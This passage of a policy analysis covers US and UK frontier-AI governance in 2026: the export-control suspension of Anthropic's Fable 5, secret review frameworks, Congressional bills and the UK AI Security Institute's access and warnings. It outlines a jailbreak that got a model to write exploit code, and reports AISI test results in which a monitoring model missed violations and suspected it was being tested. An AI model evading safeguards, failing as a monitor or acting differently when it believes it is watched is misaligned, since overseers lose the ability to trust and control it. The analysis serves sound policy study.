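The concern came from a report by researchers at Amazon, one of Anthropic's main investors. They had found a jailbreak, a way to get a model to do something its safeguards should block. With the jailbreak, Fable 5 identified several software vulnerabilities and wrote code showing how an attacker could exploit one of them.

The two sides disagreed sharply about how serious the jailbreak was. Rozenshtein quotes Sacks's claim that it enabled the "operability of a cyber weapon" and that Anthropic had refused a request to fix the problem or withdraw the model. Anthropic replied in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that the technique "essentially consists of asking the model to read a specific codebase" and fix its flaws. It said that it had received only verbal evidence and that the vulnerabilities were minor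 and already known.

Anthropic then tried the same tasks on other models. *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reported that several less capable models could find the same vulnerabilities, and that every model tested could write the exploit code, including Anthropic's small Claude Haiku 4.5 and China's Kimi K2.7. If these results are right, the jailbreak added almost no risk, and the controls denied foreigners a capability they could get from a Chinese company.

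Anthropic had an obvious interest in this result, but outsiders could repeat the test if they had the Amazon report. There is also a better argument for the government than the one Sacks made, though the government never made it publicly. Only safeguards kept Fable 5 from matching the hacking ability of Mythos 5, so even a harmless jailbreak was some evidence that a worse one might exist. Anthropic itself expects someone to eventually find a jailbreak that works for a wide range of attacks. That would justify urgent testing, and perhaps a short pause during the tests.

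Lutnick did not mention hacking in the letter. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* explains that he relied on a rule about military intelligence in a few countries, including China and Russia, although the restriction applied to foreign nationals from every country. He did not explain how the models might be used for military intelligence. The letter became public only because Bloomberg obtained it.

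Two Democrats and two Republicans in the House wrote to Lutnick asking for the technical evaluations, the criteria for lifting the restriction and the legal basis. They also asked whether other public models had the same capability and whether the department had tested them against the same standard (Office of Rep. Liccardo, *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations*, 2026). In July Jeffrey Kessler, the official in charge of export controls, told a House committee that other agencies had not reviewed the decision and were not legally required to (S&P Global, 2026).

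On the public evidence, the withdrawal was probably a false alarm. It did fairly little harm, because Anthropic could switch the models back on. But the organisations using Mythos 5 to find flaws in their own systems lost access to it for at least two weeks. Ordinary users also ended up with a slightly worse product, because the new filter interrupts more harmless programming work, though it blocks the reported technique more than 99 per cent of the time.

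### GPT-5.6 and the unpublished framework

OpenAI had planned to release GPT-5.6 to everyone on 26 June. At the government's request, it first released the model to about 20 companies that the government had approved, according to Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026). OpenAI's tests had found that the strongest version, Sol, could find bugs in the Chromium and Firefox browsers but did not turn them into a complete attack by itself. In *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol*, the company accepted the delay as a short-term step but objected to making such delays the default, arguing that they keep the best tools from defenders as well as attackers.

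The delay was short, since the administration agreed to a broad release on 8 July. But officials then took more control over early access to models. ChinaTechNews' *The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models* (2026), a repost of a CNBC report, cites two people who said the government had begun choosing which companies could use the newest models. Anthropic and OpenAI had previously made that choice themselves. A White House official denied that the government approved private releases.

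Officials finished the voluntary framework in early August and decided not to publish it. Fortune (2026) reported that the companies at the White House meeting had agreed to it, but that the public and much of the industry did not know which models it covered, what the thresholds were or who the trusted partners would be. CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* reported that it was still secret in September. In early November, The Information reported that the administration was refusing to release information about it.

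There are good reasons to keep part of the framework secret. A published hacking test could help attackers, and developers could train their models to do well or badly on it. These reasons hardly apply to the rest of the framework. Tech Policy Press suggests keeping the tests classified but publishing a simple measure, such as computing power, so developers at least know whether to expect a review. Semafor offers a less sinister explanation for the secrecy, which is that there is not much of a framework to hide yet. If so, the government was holding back models before it had worked out how to judge them.

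Secrecy also helps established companies. ICLE's *White House AI Order Gets Security Right, but Review Process Needs Guardrails* (2026) warned on the day Trump signed the order that the reviews could become gatekeeping that favoured incumbents. Opponents of regulation usually make this complaint about formal rules, but small companies can at least read those rules, while the reviews are secret.

### Is it licensing?

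Adam Conner of the Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, thinks the arrangement amounts to licensing. He made the argument in August in the Center's *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, and again, less fully, in Lawfare in October in *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026). In his view, the government now sets the standard, chooses who gets early access and decides when the public may have a model, though no single step created a licensing system. Companies can officially refuse, but they have seen what happened to Anthropic.

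People who usually disagree with Conner about regulation have reached the same conclusion. An early critic of the order wrote in the Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) that the order had produced a preapproval system in practice. Lutnick's own words also suggest this. When the controls ended, he wrote that his department had worked with Anthropic to "analyze and approve Fable 5", according to Enterprise AI World's *Anthropic Enables the Redeployment of Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*.

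For Anthropic's two models, the description is literally true, because for 18 days the company needed a licence to let foreigners use them. It is less certain for everyone else. OpenAI agreed to a request and would have faced no legal penalty for refusing. Just Security argues that courts would quickly stop any attempt to impose permits without a statute, but companies may not be willing to wait for a court. Legion Legaltech filed the first known lawsuit over the Anthropic controls on 23 June, and the government lifted them a week later. Lawfare noted in another article about the order that companies that sell to the government have a further reason to agree.

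Conner goes too far in calling the export controls a stark contradiction of Trump's order. The disclaimer means only that the order's own section on frontier models does not authorise licensing. It does not stop the Commerce Department from using powers it already has under another law, and a later section expressly preserves such powers. The disclaimer was therefore much weaker protection than it appeared, which arguably strengthens Conner's main point.

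"Licensing" fairly describes how the government treated the most capable models from two companies that summer. The best evidence against that description would be a company that released a covered model without a review and faced no consequences. The system lacks most of what makes licensing tolerable in other industries, such as a deadline for a decision, a right of appeal and a published standard, which tells a drug company, for example, what it has to prove.

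### Less law and less notice

Frazier and Rozenshtein had predicted something like this. On 26 May, when the order seemed dead, they wrote that the real choice was between careful regulation now and "indiscriminate and panicked" regulation later. Lutnick sent his letter 17 days after that. Trump had signed the order by then, but a framework two months from completion could not have helped much.

One way to test the idea is to compare Lutnick's letter with sudden orders from authorities that already had rules for the product or its data.

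| Order | Power used | Reason given | How to get it lifted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Italy stops Replika, February 2023 | Data protection law | No effective age checks, risks to children | Meet six conditions |
| California suspends Cruise, October 2023 | Driverless-car permits | Danger to the public, misleading the regulator | Apply for reinstatement |
| California bars Waymo from freeways, November 2026 | Driverless-car permits | Cars entering closed lanes | Show that the problem is fixed |
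| Commerce Department restricts Anthropic, June 2026 | Export controls | Military intelligence, without explanation | Get a licence, with no known criteria |

The companies in the first three rows got little or no more notice than Anthropic, since all three orders took effect immediately. Rules written in advance seem to make more difference after an order is issued. Luka, Cruise and Waymo knew what they had done wrong and roughly what they had to do about it, and outsiders could judge whether the regulator was right.

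The legal basis was also weaker in Anthropic's case. When someone abroad sends a question to a model, the model's weights stay on the company's servers, and the Commerce Department has traditionally treated cloud computing as a service rather than an export. In January 2026 the House passed a bill to extend export controls to remote access, which would have been unnecessary if the controls already clearly covered it. The department could reply that foreign companies copy models by collecting huge numbers of their answers. According to the Harvard Law Review, this is probably not enough, because the rules do not treat the mere possibility of extracting a technology as releasing it.

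As part of its earlier restraint, Trump's Commerce Department dropped a Biden-era rule in May 2025 that might have provided a legal basis for holding back models. The rule would have put the weights of some advanced models on the export control list. It would not clearly have covered ordinary users, since they never receive the weights, but it would have given officials a published definition of a controlled model to start from.

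The administration's feud with Anthropic could explain the episode just as well. The Pentagon had been trying since February to blacklist the company as a supply chain risk, and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth celebrated the export controls. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* quotes a suspicion that the model did not seriously frighten officials. The limits on GPT-5.6 suggest that the feud is not the full explanation, because OpenAI had no such feud. But OpenAI received a request and was delayed by less than two weeks, while Anthropic received an order that shut down a model already in use.

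Supporters of restraint can fairly object that the administration abandoned their policy, so its behaviour is no argument against them. R Street, a free-market think tank, criticised the controls, arguing that export controls need physical chokepoints, which software does not have. But frightened governments rarely keep a promise to do nothing, and they can always turn to a broad national security law. Someone who wants restraint to last therefore has a reason to support a narrow law that specifies what evidence justifies stopping a model and who can review the decision. Some companies seem to have recognised this, since by late June PYMNTS's *Tech Companies Scramble to Respond to Shifting White House AI Policies* (2026) described people in the industry as yearning for Biden-style regulation.

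### The bills in Congress

Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican who signed the letter to Lutnick, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, have drafted the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act. It would require transparency, independent audits and security testing for frontier models, and would override state law for three years. This is a much better deal for the states than the 2025 moratorium, which offered them no federal rules in exchange for ten years without regulating AI themselves. The three-year limit would also force Congress to reexamine the evidence.

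If the override began immediately but federal audits had to wait for standards, as the EU's high-risk duties did, companies might still spend much of the three years under neither federal rules nor state rules such as California's SB 53. Congress could avoid this gap by starting the override only when the federal duties apply.

A Senate draft would impose a duty of care on developers and let the government block dangerous models. A duty of care requires a company to take reasonable steps to prevent foreseeable harm. Courts usually decide whether it did so, mainly after harm has occurred, whereas the government could block a model before it causes harm. Together, the two provisions resemble California's vetoed SB 1047, except that SB 1047 let the developer decide whether to release a model.

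The Senate draft deals more directly with what went wrong in June 2026, because the government would no longer need to stretch export law to stop a model. Anthropic supports a power to block models in principle. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for one days before Lutnick's letter, provided that outside experts assessed the risk and the law protected companies against political favouritism. Without those conditions, the power would give officials a firmer legal basis for the same kind of decision.

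Conner proposes that any such power be temporary and subject to mandatory disclosure, court review and possibly a congressional override. These safeguards would barely slow the government if it could act first and justify itself within a few days. Officials could classify all the important evidence, so the law would have to let judges see it in private. Conner cites two other bills, the Frontier Act and the AI Kill Switch Act, as early attempts to address some of these problems.

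A more modest proposal, the AI Incident Reporting Act, would require the Commerce Department to tell congressional leaders when it receives a report of a serious incident. A stricter 2025 civil rights bill would require some AI systems to be evaluated before release, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026). The research service also notes that if a major developer declined to join the voluntary framework, only a law could close the resulting gaps.

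The Congress elected in November 2026 meets on 3 January 2027. Any bill not passed by then lapses, and its sponsors must introduce it again. Until Congress passes a bill, the Commerce Department can send another letter like the one it sent Anthropic.

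## United Kingdom: from avoiding alarm to warning of lost control

Britain has no law on frontier models and has never taken such a model off the market. Since 2023 its governments have studied the risks, relied on developers to voluntarily let officials test new models, and promised to legislate later. In autumn 2026, ministers began to disagree in public about how alarmed to be and whether a law would help.

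### Study first, legislate later

In March 2023 Rishi Sunak's Conservative government published a white paper, a statement of planned policy, called *A pro-innovation approach to AI regulation*. It left AI to existing regulators, such as those for medicines and data protection, and gave them five principles with no legal force, including safety, fairness and transparency.

In a speech that October, Sunak said that humanity could lose control of AI in the most extreme cases, but that he did not want to be alarmist. He also doubted that anyone could write sensible laws for something they did not yet fully understand. A week later he hosted a summit at Bletchley Park, where leading developers agreed to let governments test their models before release. His government set up the AI Safety Institute to do the testing. Labour renamed it the AI Security Institute (AISI) in 2025 and had it concentrate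 on crime and national security.

Some people thought even this was too alarmist. In February 2024 a House of Lords committee complained that policy had become too focused on a narrow view of safety, according to SCL, a society for technology lawyers. Woollacott's *The UK government's AI goals are being stifled by 'apocalyptic concerns'* quoted two analysts who called the emphasis on existential risk misguided. That May a Commons committee judged it right to leave AI to each sector's regulator (Wired-Gov's *We must fundamentally change the way we think about Artificial Intelligence*). But the same committee found that some developers had not let the Institute test their models before release, despite the Bletchley agreement (Rowe's *MPs on AI*).

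Labour won the 2024 election promising binding rules for the developers of the most powerful models. It then postponed the bill repeatedly and had still not introduced it by September 2026, according to *Parliament says UK AI rules are not fit for purpose* (Heaton, 2026). A government witness told the UK Parliament that ministers wanted to build up expertise first and then regulate quickly where things went wrong, because "static forms of regulation" might not suit the technology.

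Britain did about half of what Winter and Bullock recommend. It built a competent institution early. AISI's American counterpart gets about $10 million a year, an eighth of AISI's budget, according to ABC News' *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point* (2026). But Winter and Bullock also wanted reporting rules, and Britain never required developers to report anything to AISI. AISI was much like the observatory that prof serious proposed, except that companies could stop cooperating at any time.

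### Losing access without passing a law

In May 2026 a minister praised AISI in the Commons for working with all the frontier companies before they released their models, including with Anthropic on Mythos (Westminster Brief). On 9 September, *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body* (Kelly, 2026) reported that Anthropic had left AISI out of its pre-release testing for the first time. By 25 September, OpenAI was reportedly withholding new models too (Kelly, 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*).

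A likely reason emerged on 11 October. According to a Telegraph story relayed in The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026), the Trump administration had asked American developers not to share new models with AISI before release, but had now dropped the request. The next day, *UK to keep testing OpenAI and Anthropic models before release* (Stan, 2026) reported AI minister Kanishka Narayan's assurance that early access would continue.

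The gap lasted about a month and came soon after OpenAI's agents had reached Hugging Face and OpenAI had rated a model Critical for hacking. People who want a law can fairly say that voluntary access failed when Britain most needed it.

But a law might have failed too. If Parliament had required access, American companies would have had to defy either Britain or the US government, which had forced Anthropic to withdraw two models in June. They would probably have defied Britain. Still, restraint did not protect Britain's early access either, since Britain lost it without having regulated anybody.

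On 4 September, Chi Onwurah, who chairs the Commons science committee, asked Narayan whether voluntary commitments were still enough after the Hugging Face incident. In the same letter, *AI safety and ARIA governance* (House of Commons, 2026), she asked how Matt Clifford, a former AI adviser to the prime minister, could chair a public research agency while taking a lobbying job at Anthropic.

### "Doomerism" and the ten gaps

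On 28 September Narayan told Labour's annual conference that testing was "clearly insufficient" and that ministers had to listen when people in AI companies were very worried. But Ahmed (2026) reported in *U.K.'s AI lead calls for countries to ‘harden and build defenses’* that Narayan thought it took some severe "logical loops" to turn the risks into a threat to humanity's existence, and that he was more concerned about hacking.

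Three days later, Politics Home's *There Is Too Much Westminster 'Doomerism' About Artificial Intelligence, Says AI Minister* (2026) reported that Narayan wanted a middle ground between "doomerism" and "boomerism". On 8 October, Breese (2026), in *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety*, described the government as struggling to agree on how far rules should go and which risks they should address. Rough (2026), in *AI safety*, a briefing for MPs, noted continuing disagreement among researchers about what the risks were and how likely they were.

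Narayan's emphasis was reasonable, because testers had measured AI's ability to hack and nobody had measured a risk of extinction. But someone who finds extinction far-fetched could still want a new British law giving the government the right to test models, since the risk of hacking alone might justify one.

The Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (18 November 2026) identifies ten gaps in British law. Five concern information: officials have no right of access to models, nobody independently verifies companies' safety claims, developers need not report incidents or show evidence of safety before release, and whistleblowers have too little protection. Three concern control: the government cannot halt a deployment, there are too few limits on what companies do with models internally, and there are no special safeguards for irreversible releases.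 The other two are weak liability and the lack of agreed risk thresholds.

The committee argued that voluntary cooperation does not guarantee access, disclosure of incidents or action "when public and company safety assessments differ". The events of September were good evidence for its point about access. Its point about disagreement is also persuasive. A power to stop a release matters mainly when the company thinks the government is wrong, because a company that accepts its model is dangerous may hold it back anyway, as OpenAI did with GPT-6 Astra.

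The committee also claimed that people will not adopt AI widely unless they trust it, so good rules would help growth. This is less convincing, because ChatGPT reached 800 million weekly users before any law on frontier models had taken effect in Britain or the United States.

### What the Institute measured and what it projected

On 29 November, AISI's directors sent Prime Minister Andy Burnham a four-page letter warning that AI companies were using AI to build their next models, which might eventually improve themselves with little human involvement (de Zoete and Burnikell, 2026, *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute*).

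Their main conclusion was that they "believe, though remain highly uncertain", that AI's capabilities could advance faster than people's ability to oversee and control them. *UK Warns AI Is Outpacing Human Oversight* (Faisal, 2026) presents this warning alongside test results and figures from the companies. The table lists the three separately.

| Finding or claim | Basis | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
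| GPT-6.2 Astra missed known safety violations in 19 per cent of the transcripts it reviewed, or 51 per cent when it also saw the model's reasoning | Measured by AISI | One model, in a test |
| GPT-6.2 Astra suspected a test in 85 per cent of runs | Measured by AISI | It may behave differently in real use |
| AI led 26 per cent of Anthropic's research and development work in August, up from under 1 per cent in February | Reported by the company | No independent audit |
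| OpenAI's research agents did work in September valued at about twice its researchers' pay, excluding shares | Reported by the company | Value of usage, not of results |
| AI could outpace human oversight | Projected by AISI | "Highly uncertain" |

The first result matters because developers can use one AI model to check another's work. If two reviewers each missed 19 per cent of violations independently, together they would miss only about 4 per cent. But two copies of the same model would probably miss many of the same violations, so adding a second copy might help much less.

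The company figures are harder to interpret. Anthropic's share grew at least 26-fold in six months, but it can only rise another fourfold before it reaches 100 per cent. The last part of the work may also be the hardest to hand over. The trend is decent evidence that AI is doing more of the research, but we can't tell from it whether or when people would stop being necessary.

The directors also wrote that there was "no reliable evidence" that current safety techniques would be adequate for much more capable systems. A government that banned such systems because of a lack of evidence for safety, rather than evidence of danger, would be applying the strong form of the precautionary principle. Developers could fairly object that nobody can test a safety technique on a system that does not exist. On the four-level scale, the oversight failures are measured capability, while loss of control is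 still conjecture, though better informed than in 2023.

### Burnham's principles and the attack on the benefits system

Burnham presented the warning to a committee of MPs on 30 November. He said the world was approaching a dangerous tipping point, but that it was not "all doom" and he did not wish to be alarmist, according to The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026). Sunak had said much the same three years earlier. The main difference was that Burnham had three years of AISI's test results to draw on.

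He set out four principles, which appear in the Prime Minister's Office's *Prime Minister Andy Burnham* (2026):

1. People can tell when AI is going wrong and step in.
2. Developers are open about risks and quick to report incidents.
3. Independent experts can check how developers manage those risks.
4. AI serves the public good, and bad actors cannot get hold of it.

Burnham wants the G20, a group of the world's largest economies, to agree to the principles as a "Manchester Compact" in November 2027. The second and third principles would fill two of the committee's gaps, but he announced no law to put them into effect in Britain. He did create a cabinet committee on AI, which he will chair.

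Burnham could also point to harm that had already happened. The week before, a cyberattack had forced the Department for Work and Pensions, which pays benefits and state pensions, to take some services offline. He told MPs that the attackers had used AI tools, and that there had been more AI-assisted attacks in November than in the previous six months combined.

If that count is right, November had more than six times as many attacks as the average for those months. But without the underlying numbers, we can't tell whether that means seven attacks or seven hundred. Investigators may also have been looking harder for signs of AI after the summer's incidents. The evidence about the benefits attack was also weaker than Burnham's remark to MPs implied, since his office wrote only that the attack's "speed and nature" suggested AI was involved. Officials had not yet determined who was responsible.

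The disruption was real and easily passes the first step of Schwarz's test, but it is less clear which rule it supports. A right to test frontier models would not have helped if the attackers had used an open-weight model, or if they could have succeeded without AI. The attack is a better argument for stronger cyber defences, as part of the resilience that Kapoor and colleagues want. Burnham's government is pursuing a bill that would make essential services report serious attacks within 24 hours. The bill does not yet cover government services, so it would not apply to the department that had just been attacked. Ministers have promised only to review this exclusion.

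On 2 December, Lynch (2026) reported that Narayan, the AI minister, had suggested he was worried about the risk of human extinction. This need not be a complete reversal, because someone can worry about an unlikely disaster and still think that Westminster talks about it too much. But two months earlier he had stressed how unlikely extinction was, and the government's own experts had since sent their letter.

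### Could Britain act alone?

Four days later, the business secretary, Jonathan Reynolds, ruled out a new law to slow frontier AI. He told the BBC that it was "not as easy" as passing a law and making the risks go away (Corbett (2026), in *UK cannot pass a law to make AI risks go away*). The most advanced models come from the United States and then, after a delay, from China. Reynolds said that no single country could legislate for them, and that a country that tried might lose access to them (Faisal (2026), in *UK Rejects New Law to Slow Frontier AI*). He also opposed legally requiring independent tests before release, days after the head of MI6, Britain's foreign intelligence service, had called for such testing to become the norm.

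His argument from limited jurisdiction is strong for global dangers. If Britain banned a model that could help people start an epidemic, the ban would not affect the more than 99 per cent of the world's population who live elsewhere, and the disease could still reach Britain. The business committee accepts much of this. It notes that American and Chinese companies, outside British jurisdiction, develop most of the leading models, both closed and open-weight.

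The argument is much weaker for harm that happens in Britain. The Joint Committee on Human Rights' *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (September 2026) describes AI that profiles prisoners in ways that disproportionately affect ethnic minorities, and AI that flags workers for discipline without reasonable cause. Parliament can regulate the prisons and employers that use these systems, even if the developer is based abroad. The committee called the existing law "patchy and confused" and wanted the government to act immediately.

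Reynolds also exaggerated when he suggested that Britain would be making rules with nobody to regulate, because Google DeepMind has its headquarters in London. *Reynolds says UK AI law is ‘not something any one country could pass’* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Liam Byrne, who chairs the business committee, replied that Parliament could still set the terms for AI sold in Britain. New York, whose economy is only about two-thirds the size of Britain's, has passed safety duties for large developers, though American companies would find it much harder to leave New York than Britain.

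The fear of losing access has some basis. In 2023 Google launched its chatbot Bard in the EU almost four months later than in Britain, after privacy regulators raised concerns. The business committee calculates that AI could add up to £38 billion a year to British output. On the very pessimistic assumption that losing the newest models for a year would cost all of that, a law with a 5 per cent chance of causing the loss would have an expected cost of £1.9 billion. The Cyber Monitoring Centre estimated that a 2025 cyberattack on the carmaker Jaguar Land Rover cost the country about the same amount, so a law that prevented one attack of that size would break even. But nobody has shown that access to models would prevent one.

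Burnham and Reynolds can both be right if nothing short of an international agreement would work. But Trump has dismissed international guardrails, and the White House had reportedly urged G20 members to leave the subject alone. If the United States refuses to sign, Britain will have waited another year for an agreement that leaves out most of the leading developers. A year is a long time at the pace AISI has measured, and Burnham admitted that the world could not wait for the leaders' summit.

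Britain could begin with duties that companies already have elsewhere, for example by requiring them to send AISI the incident reports and risk assessments they prepare for the EU. This would burden developers very little, so it would be a poor reason to withhold a model from British users. But documents can't replace testing the model itself, and such a law would not have given AISI access to Mythos 5.1 in September.
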